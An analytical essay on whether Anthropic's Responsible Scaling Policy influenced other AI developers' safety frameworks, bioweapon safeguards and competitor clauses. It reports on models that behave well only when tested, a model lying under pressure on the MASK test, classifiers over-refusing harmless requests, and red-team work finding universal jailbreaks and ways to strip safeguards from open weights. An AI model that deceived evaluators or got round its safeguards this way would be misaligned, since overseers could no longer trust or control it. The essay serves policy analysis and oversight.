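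Google also signed the Seoul commitments, which would have required it to publish a framework by February 2025. Unless those commitments themselves depended on the RSP, Anthropic's example could have led Google DeepMind to publish its framework at most about nine months earlier than it otherwise would have.

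## Companies that adopted a framework late or not at all

After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nine more companies published a safety framework. At least six did so in February 2025, the month the promise made at the Seoul summit fell due. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February.

| Company | First framework | Months after the RSP | Days before or after the Seoul deadline |
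|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, Magic | Mid-2024 | 9 to 11 | Six to eight months before |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16½ | 7 days before |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | About 17 | Same month |
| Amazon | February 2025 | About 17 | Same month |
| Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | About 17 | Same month |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | About 17 | Within weeks |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025; the surviving copy has the date 20 February | About 17 | At most 10 days after |
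| xAI (full version) | 20 August 2025 | 23 | 191 days after |

These dates fit badly with Amodei's account of the race to the top. If companies had written frameworks because they were losing recruits to Anthropic, the frameworks should have appeared at scattered times during 2023 and 2024, as each company noticed its losses. Instead, they clustered around a date the companies had agreed with two governments. That looks more like mild coercion, even though nobody could punish a company for missing the date.

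Two companies adopted frameworks earlier. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had signed the commitments in Seoul and adopted its framework ahead of time. Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, is probably the best candidate in the table for a voluntary follower, because it was not among the sixteen original signatories.

Magic's policy required little of it at the time, though. METR records that Magic called its danger levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. One of the four dangers the policy covered was a model that replicates and adapts without human help. METR's predecessor had tested GPT-4 for much the same ability, so Magic could have taken the idea from METR as easily as from Anthropic.

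### Whom Microsoft and Amazon resemble

The late adopters copied from their competitors, but the clearest borrowings in their frameworks are from OpenAI and Google DeepMind rather than Anthropic. Microsoft classifies each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as in the 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran a safety board with it. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, yet it calls its danger levels "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is almost Google DeepMind's term. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, warns about a model that could help someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, which closely resembles a line in OpenAI's beta.

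In Gächter and Renner's laboratory games, followers' expectations similarly depended more on what other followers had done than on the leader. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may themselves have been following Anthropic, in which case some of its influence reached Microsoft and Amazon through them.

Amazon also left out one of the more demanding parts, conditions for halting a model's development. According to METR's survey, Amazon has conditions only for halting deployment, while Microsoft has them for both. Amazon could therefore keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release.

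### Meta

Before it had a framework, Meta made the same general promises to governments as its main rivals, including the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. It also released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. That made a policy like the RSP harder to adopt, because a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards.

Meta was also less exposed than most to pressure from customers. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that the company's business did not rely on selling access to AI models, according to Fortune (2025). Meta would therefore have lost very little revenue if a customer had chosen Claude for its safety record.

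Meta (2025) opened its first framework by stating that the document was in line with the commitments the company had signed in May 2024. The framework has three risk levels. Meta would release a model at the moderate level and hold back one at the high level until safeguards reduced the risk. On paper, it also committed to stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk.

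Meta's framework was narrower than Anthropic's 2023 policy. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not models that copy themselves or escape control. It set no testing interval. Meta promised to protect a critical model's weights from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", whereas Anthropic had specified the kinds of attackers its security had to withstand.

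The critical level was also hard to reach. A model had to "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, and Meta considered only catastrophes that nobody could already cause with existing tools. If a competitor released a model that made an attack possible, that attack might no longer count as new. The rule could therefore have worked like a competitor clause, though Meta never described it as one.

Zuckerberg became more cautious about open release in July 2025, when he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a second version of the framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark.

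Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is much fuller. Meta added loss of control as a third area of danger, including models that behave well only when they detect a test. It promised to publish a report on each major release and named the two executives responsible for risk decisions. It also closed most of the loophole about existing tools by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI.

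Meta now gives some numbers too. It doesn't require harder cyber tests for a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. As an illustration for biology, Meta would want a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when users try standard tricks to get round its safeguards. The 40% figure is less demanding than the 2023 RSP, which required expert attackers to fail.

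Meta has changed its instruction for a critical model from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, treated this as backsliding. Meta still says it will continue development only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to the moderate level, whereas the first version required it only to identify adequate safeguards before resuming. The new wording does sound weaker, but how much weaker the rule is depends on how Meta itself judges "acceptable levels" of risk.

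Meta published this version of its framework three months after California's SB 53 took effect, and the version still appears to be current in December 2026. The law is a good explanation for Meta's added promise to send the authorities, where appropriate, summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. Meta also plans to publish a description of how its models should behave, which it calls a "model spec", OpenAI's name for such a document.

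### xAI

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had warned about AI for years before his company had a safety policy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill. xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. It recruits from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic, so by Amodei's account it should have felt the pressure strongly.

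xAI had an eight-page draft ready in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), so it did not cover any model that the company was then selling or training. Many thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%", followed by an example. The company promised an updated version within three months.

The RSP matched safeguards to a model's abilities, whereas xAI planned to run the model on public tests and consider its safeguards adequate if the scores stayed within set limits. The example limits were fairly strict. xAI suggested 15% for a test of practical virology on which the best models of the time scored 35.4%. But it had not adopted any of these limits, and it said the benefits of a release might outweigh a bad result.

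The full version, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), appeared about three months after the company had promised it. Under its firm limit on dishonesty, xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher describes the episode in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about findings by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

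xAI rewrote the document in December 2025 to comply with California's law. xAI (2025) kept the limit on lying and a second limit, under which a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This version also contains a small trace of Anthropic's influence, since xAI measured flattery in its models with a method that it credits to Anthropic. It had adopted a published research tool, which costs much less than adopting a policy.

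The latest version of xAI's framework took effect on 30 June 2026 and appears to still be in force. It takes its four areas of risk from the EU's code of practice (xAI, 2026). One of them, harmful manipulation, was not a main category in earlier versions. xAI now promises to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. This is an improvement on paper, because METR had found no condition for halting development in the earlier framework. But the new version drops both earlier numerical limits without giving new ones.

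Removing the numbers also removes an easy way to prove a violation under SB 53, though xAI has not said that this is why it removed them. Its finances may also matter, because delays are harder on a company with little revenue. When xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue.

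### Companies that signed and did not deliver

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

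Some of the twelve had not fully kept the promise either. The Midas Project (2025) checked the signatories just after the deadline and found that most, including Meta despite its new framework, had failed to meet at least one part of it.

The French company Mistral is the most difficult case for the race to the top. It had promised a framework, and it also had commercial and legal reasons to write one, because it sells to Western businesses, competes for Western researchers and is subject to the EU's AI Act. It still had not published one by June 2026.

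### The Chinese developers

Chinese companies have the weakest ties to the recruits and customers through whom Anthropic's example is supposed to spread. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and few engineers there are choosing between a job at DeepSeek and one at Anthropic. If safety practices do spread this way, Chinese companies should be among the last to adopt them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had published a safety framework by June 2026. Of the three, only Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. According to the previous *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Z.ai had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but six months later it still had no framework.

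They have published some safety information. The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai for being more open than other Chinese companies and for having some procedures for handling incidents. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Z.ai also answered the institute's survey.

This pattern fits Amodei's account and the government explanation equally well. Western governments have little influence over these companies, and China regulates AI through its own binding laws and technical standards, so developers there have less reason to write voluntary policies for foreign readers. Mistral and xAI are more informative cases, because they could easily see Anthropic's example and still did little.

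### Adler's objection and a reply

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make companies somewhat safer. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and once one company has a solution, its rivals feel pressure to find one too. But he objects that pressure to be safer cannot ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Anthropic often cites its framework as evidence that the race works. Adler writes that if this is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one", since Meta took 17 months to publish a framework.

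Speed matters because models improve quickly. In those 17 months, Anthropic replaced Claude 2 with several stronger generations of models. But Adler's main point is that one careless developer is all it takes to cause a catastrophe, so persuading most developers can still fail to prevent one. He concludes that governments must also set a minimum standard for everyone, and notes that Anthropic has never claimed the race is enough.

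Defenders of the frameworks reply that even uneven adoption is useful, because outsiders can press a company on a promise it has published. Anthropic, as the leader, can face this pressure too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous levels of skill at AI research.

Events in 2026 partly support this reply. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and classified it as highly capable at cyberattacks. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not fully put in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. The same month, the Midas Project asked Google whether it had tested its upgraded Gemini Deep Think for new dangers. Google first pointed to its tests of an older model. When asked again, it said it had run additional tests.

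Critics would have had much less basis for criticizing any of the three companies, including xAI, without published frameworks. But Gallagher does not report that any of the companies withdrew a model. Outsiders got explanations, and in Google's case a little more information. Another weakness is that a company can delete the sentence outsiders are using against it, as xAI later did with its limit on lying.

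### How outsiders rate the frameworks

METR's December 2025 survey checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting deployment. Only eight have conditions for halting development, and seven promise to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The most common elements are mostly ones a company can satisfy without delaying a model. The survey does not score the quality of each element.

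SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores the quality of companies' frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria, taken partly from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and groups them by how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the process. This is a tougher comparison than ranking AI companies against each other, because even the best AI company's framework can fall far short of what a nuclear operator has to do.

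The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four headings but left the grading to its own experts. For the July 2026 index, a panel of seven reviewed evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which deals with safety frameworks. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Published a framework by June 2026 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
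|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not included | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. Alibaba's grade rose although it hadn't published a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped its pause commitment, a change that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The larger gaps are more believable, and they match what the frameworks contain. Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, while xAI's had no clear procedure for making a decision about release when a threshold was breached.

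### Whether the documents are converging

The frameworks are becoming more alike in what they cover. Meta added loss of control, Google DeepMind and xAI added manipulation, and several companies now publish fuller reports on their tests. Much of this followed the laws in California and the EU. The regulators' influence is clearest in xAI's framework, which borrows their vocabulary. Quality still varies a great deal, as the gap between Anthropic's grade and xAI's suggests.

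Companies' promises to stop are also converging, but on weaker commitments. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Gallagher predicts that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. Meta's second framework is a partial counterexample, since it is more demanding than the first in most respects, though not in its wording on stopping.

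The weakest frameworks matter more now that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have competitor clauses. A company like xAI, which adopted a framework late and committed to little in it, can give more careful developers a reason to lower their standards.

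## Safeguards against biological weapons

If rivals copied Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, they made a bigger commitment than they would have by copying a document, because a filter costs a company money and loses it goodwill for as long as the model is on sale.

Anthropic claims only that "some companies" introduced similar filters. It says this in a passage about the RSP's influence, but does not say that the RSP caused those companies to add them.

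### What Anthropic did in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. The capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model was far enough below this threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution and kept open the option of removing them.

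The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that can stop Claude partway through an answer. To train them, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, borderline or clearly acceptable, and then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic's main worry in designing the filters was a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. It had concluded from talking to biosecurity experts that an amateur would need help with many steps over weeks or months, so it did not design the filters to hide single facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also checked past conversations with slower and more accurate tools, paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and exempted some vetted organisations from the filters.

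ASL-3 also required security for the model's weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without any classifier. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, required two people to authorise sensitive actions, and controlled what software could run on employees' machines. It designed these measures to protect against non-state attackers.

The standard was weaker than the 2023 version, which required that expert attackers fail. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the current wording as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledges that people could reasonably read it more strictly. Anthropic's testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it had fixes for.

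### What the filters cost

Anthropic had announced the method on 3 February 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. In the paper of the same name, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that an improved version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in their sample of 5,000 conversations.

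Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. A year later, however, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), a group of Anthropic researchers that included Sharma, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Neither figure is exactly the cost of ASL-3 at launch, since Anthropic used smaller classifiers in its products and described the extra computing only as "moderate".

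The newer system is much cheaper. A simple probe reads the model's own internal activity during every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing cost at one fortieth of that of an intermediate design, which had itself cost about 50% more than the first generation. If the first generation added 23.7%, the new one adds roughly

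23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%.

This is only a rough estimate, because the systems guarded different models.

The fall in cost helps Anthropic's argument, since the company did expensive early work and published the results. *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, a news story about the launch of Opus 4, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan thought the company could improve safety practices elsewhere if it showed that it could restrain itself without an economic hit. But a rival that adopts such a filter at a cost of 1% sacrifices much less than one that does so at 24%, so later adoption is weaker evidence that companies will copy something costly.

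### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky, who was working on the RSP at Anthropic, believes the company's systems would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy. Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP had put pressure on them to solve the problem.

He emphasizes the work that followed the research even more. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customer complaints, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers, other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The RSP made it clear to all of them that the company had publicly committed itself to this goal, and a senior official kept track of decisions that might endanger it.

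Karnofsky is much less sure that the result was worth the effort. He does not consider amateurs with chemical or biological weapons one of the gravest dangers from AI, and he concedes that the researchers might have had more valuable work to do. On security, he thinks limiting outgoing data was a reasonable bet but may have drawn effort away from duller improvements that would have protected Anthropic against more kinds of attack. Employees disagreed about whether the standard covered a skilled insider with authorised access to the weights.

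His judgment of the policy is somewhat less reliable because he helped to run it, though his doubts make it more believable. If he is right, the biology thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published could have put similar pressure on their own staff. In that case, Anthropic's example may have mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when its rivals were deciding whether to write down such thresholds.

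### What the other companies did, and why

| Date | Company and model | What the company concluded about the model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Below its High threshold, but its models were close | A monitor that could block biological and chemical answers |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Classifiers and tighter security |
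| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | No definitive proof that it was High, but treated it as High | Two stages of monitoring on all traffic, and account bans |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | At the early-warning level; needed more study to decide on the threshold itself | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring and account limits |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Below the threshold and the early-warning level | Kept safeguards as a precaution |

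OpenAI had a blocking monitor on its models five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It described the monitor in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's framework did not require a report on safeguards for models below the High threshold, but the company expected to cross that threshold soon and wanted to prepare. The monitor missed four of the 309 unsafe conversations that OpenAI's red-teamers had collected, but this test did not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked.

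Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 therefore cannot explain OpenAI's first monitor. Anthropic's February paper came out ten weeks before the monitor and could conceivably have influenced it, but OpenAI described the monitor as similar to one it already used for image generation, and wrote in July that its biological safeguards drew on more than a year of work.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published four weeks after Opus 4, gave the company's own reasons for its safeguards and did not mention Anthropic. OpenAI thought it would be wrong to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were enough. It had already introduced early versions of them on o3 and was using these to fix problems in the technology and in its human reviews.

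ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that judges whether an answer is safe to show.

OpenAI chose to block too much rather than too little. On a deliberately difficult test set of borderline cases and past failures, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. That harmless share should be lower in ordinary use, but the trade-off will still annoy some biologists. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

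Google DeepMind acted on its own early-warning tests. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to set off an alert. The company's security already met the second of RAND's five levels, which was all its framework required for this danger and looks like a lower bar than Anthropic's. The model also refused some harmless requests and scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions. Google did not say how much of that came from the biological safeguards.

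Further analysis showed that Deep Think had not crossed the threshold after all, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. Like OpenAI's monitor on o3, these safeguards went beyond what the company's thresholds required, so they are better evidence of changed conduct than either company's framework.

xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry applied whatever the model's abilities, so no capability threshold triggered it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's refusal tests, even when testers used jailbreaks. It did worse on a test of harmful multi-step tasks, with a rate of 8% to 10%. These scores are poor evidence that xAI followed Anthropic, because developers were training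 models to refuse dangerous requests long before ASL-3.

Meta's example targets for refusing dangerous biology questions date from April 2026. By then, California's law was in force and three competitors had introduced their own safeguards.

### Whether the models simply became capable at the same time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted precautionary safeguards for biology within about ten weeks in the summer of 2025. The simplest explanation is that their models reached similar capabilities at about the same time.

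Their thresholds were also similar. Anthropic's concerned people with a basic technical education, OpenAI's concerned novices with some relevant training, and Google DeepMind's concerned attackers with few resources. Three companies with similar models and similar rules would probably have reached the same point within months even if they had ignored each other.

Before releasing o3, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Even its older GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

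eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that 26 nations agreed in May 2024 to work together on risk thresholds for AI that could help create biological weapons. The British government's international report on AI safety drew attention to the danger again in February 2025.

Greater capability does not fully explain OpenAI's change of mind between April and July. A critic who analyses companies' safety claims pointed out in the blog post *ChatGPT Agent* that the new product performed much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. Anthropic had meanwhile restricted a model because it could not prove the model was safe enough, and OpenAI and then Google DeepMind used almost the same reasoning. None of the three had shown that its model crossed its risk threshold, and each could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to delay safeguards.

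Anthropic's example most plausibly mattered here. Once one company had added safeguards because it couldn't rule out danger, a competitor with a similar model would have looked careless if it had demanded proof of danger before doing the same. But OpenAI also had other reasons to add safeguards. SecureBio's testers found that the agent's ability to gather and combine sources gave it some new capabilities useful to an attacker, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. OpenAI had been preparing since at least the spring, so it might well have made the same decision in July without Anthropic.

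### Similar designs and shared advisers

Besides the filter, OpenAI's July safeguards share several features with those Anthropic had published eight weeks earlier. Both companies assumed that an attacker would need weeks or months of help, and concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Both paid outsiders to find these jailbreaks, planned for "rapid remediation" when one was found, and offered looser access to vetted organisations.

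Eight weeks would have been long enough to borrow some wording, but hardly to build all this from nothing. The companies also shared advisers. SecureBio helped both work out how an attacker might use a model. Anthropic drew on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which both companies belong. The forum also coordinated and helped pay for a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices, and Google DeepMind used the trial's early results in assessing Gemini 3 Pro.

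OpenAI published at least one idea before Anthropic did, describing its two-stage filter in July 2025. Cunningham and colleagues published Anthropic's version the following January. Anthropic may not have copied it, since engineers commonly run a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. But if OpenAI's bug bounty counts as a sign of Anthropic's influence, the filter should also count as a sign of OpenAI's influence on Anthropic.

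The security half of ASL-3 is harder to compare. OpenAI listed access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data for ChatGPT Agent. The same critic complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether these met its own High standard, which was too vague for an outsider to check anyway. A race driven by reputation would probably improve filters more than security, because customers notice when a filter blocks them but cannot see how well a company guards its weights.

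### How well the safeguards hold up

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of OpenAI's safeguards in four rounds and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text, so its task was easier than a real attacker's.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let it get past some of the defences but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. This is a rare independent comparison across models, but it comes from OpenAI's own system card, which does not name the other models.

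Anthropic's figures come mostly from contests it ran itself. In a public challenge against an earlier set of classifiers, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the first of eight questions. Only four got past all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared several designs by counting serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. The first generation had 0.019 and its immediate successor had 0.009. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a single method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

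These results can't be used to rank the companies, because the testers asked different questions, had different amounts of inside information and defined success differently. Google DeepMind's outside testers looked mainly at what Gemini 3 Pro could do, rather than how easily someone could get around its safeguards. A proper comparison would have the same attackers try the same questions on each company's current product.

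The tests do support the claim that both Anthropic and OpenAI built real safeguards. When Anthropic set its ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. By 2025, skilled people needed days to find one for Claude, and OpenAI was paying specialists to look for them in its own product.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these safeguards work for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. A classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer cannot ban their account, read their conversations or patch a jailbreak on a copy it no longer controls.

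Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so companies that do release weights, such as Meta with its Llama models, Mistral and DeepSeek, can learn little from its example. To follow it fully, they would have to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, and some of them would lose their main way of competing.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did some of this for o3, in addition to using a monitor. Unlike a classifier, filtering still has an effect after the model's weights are released, but a user with the right data and enough skill could teach the model what its developer left out.

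A capable open model also weakens the case for safeguards on other models. An attacker refused by Claude can use the open model instead, and Google DeepMind's framework allows the existence of a comparable model with weaker safeguards to count in favour of a release. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that not every developer would take the same precautions, and called for defences that do not depend on any AI company's restraint, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and earlier detection of new pathogens.

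## Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The worry that other developers would not take the same precautions was also Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. In the third version of the RSP, Anthropic promises to hold back only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, rather than to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. It had already made the commitment conditional in 2024, so the change was smaller than many readers thought. But a pause was the largest sacrifice Anthropic had ever offered to make first, which made it the hardest test of leading by example.

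### How the promise became conditional

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with governments, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The second version, of 15 October 2024, had a much broader exception, although in 2023 Anthropic had refused to treat competitors' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. This was allowed because Anthropic would be adding only a little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government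 to regulate.

Anthropic also relaxed the rules meant to trigger a pause. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the next tier's tests before it built a model that needed the current tier.

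On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

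### Competitor clauses at other companies

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework took competitors' models into account in some way, according to Williams and colleagues.

| Company | Date | How other companies' models can affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
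| Meta | 3 February 2025 | It treats a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts only help beyond other public research and tools, which might include models |
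| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | It drops the February wording, but may adjust security levels if similar public models have weaker security |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | It promises the strongest safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have them too |

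Google DeepMind's clause appeared sixteen weeks after Anthropic's, and OpenAI's six months after. If moving after Anthropic counts as evidence that rivals followed its lead in adopting frameworks, it should also count as evidence that they followed its lead in loosening them.

OpenAI's clause is the closest match. Both companies address the case where another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both argue that their own restraint would then achieve little, and both promise to say publicly what they are doing. But OpenAI set stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released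 a similar one.

METR had suggested such a clause in 2023, so OpenAI didn't need to get the idea from Anthropic. Companies also need an example much less when a rule saves them money than when it costs them money. Anthropic probably made such clauses easier to defend, since OpenAI's critics could no longer point to the most careful company as a counterexample.

Williams and colleagues doubt the reasoning behind the clauses. A company would have to show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but companies struggle to assess even their own models. It would also have to show that lowering its safeguards adds no real danger. For misuse, this is true only if would-be attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

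The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a second independent model with the same chance raises the combined risk to almost 2%, and having six raises it to nearly 6%. Each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

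### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, nor even teams backed by the most powerful states could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

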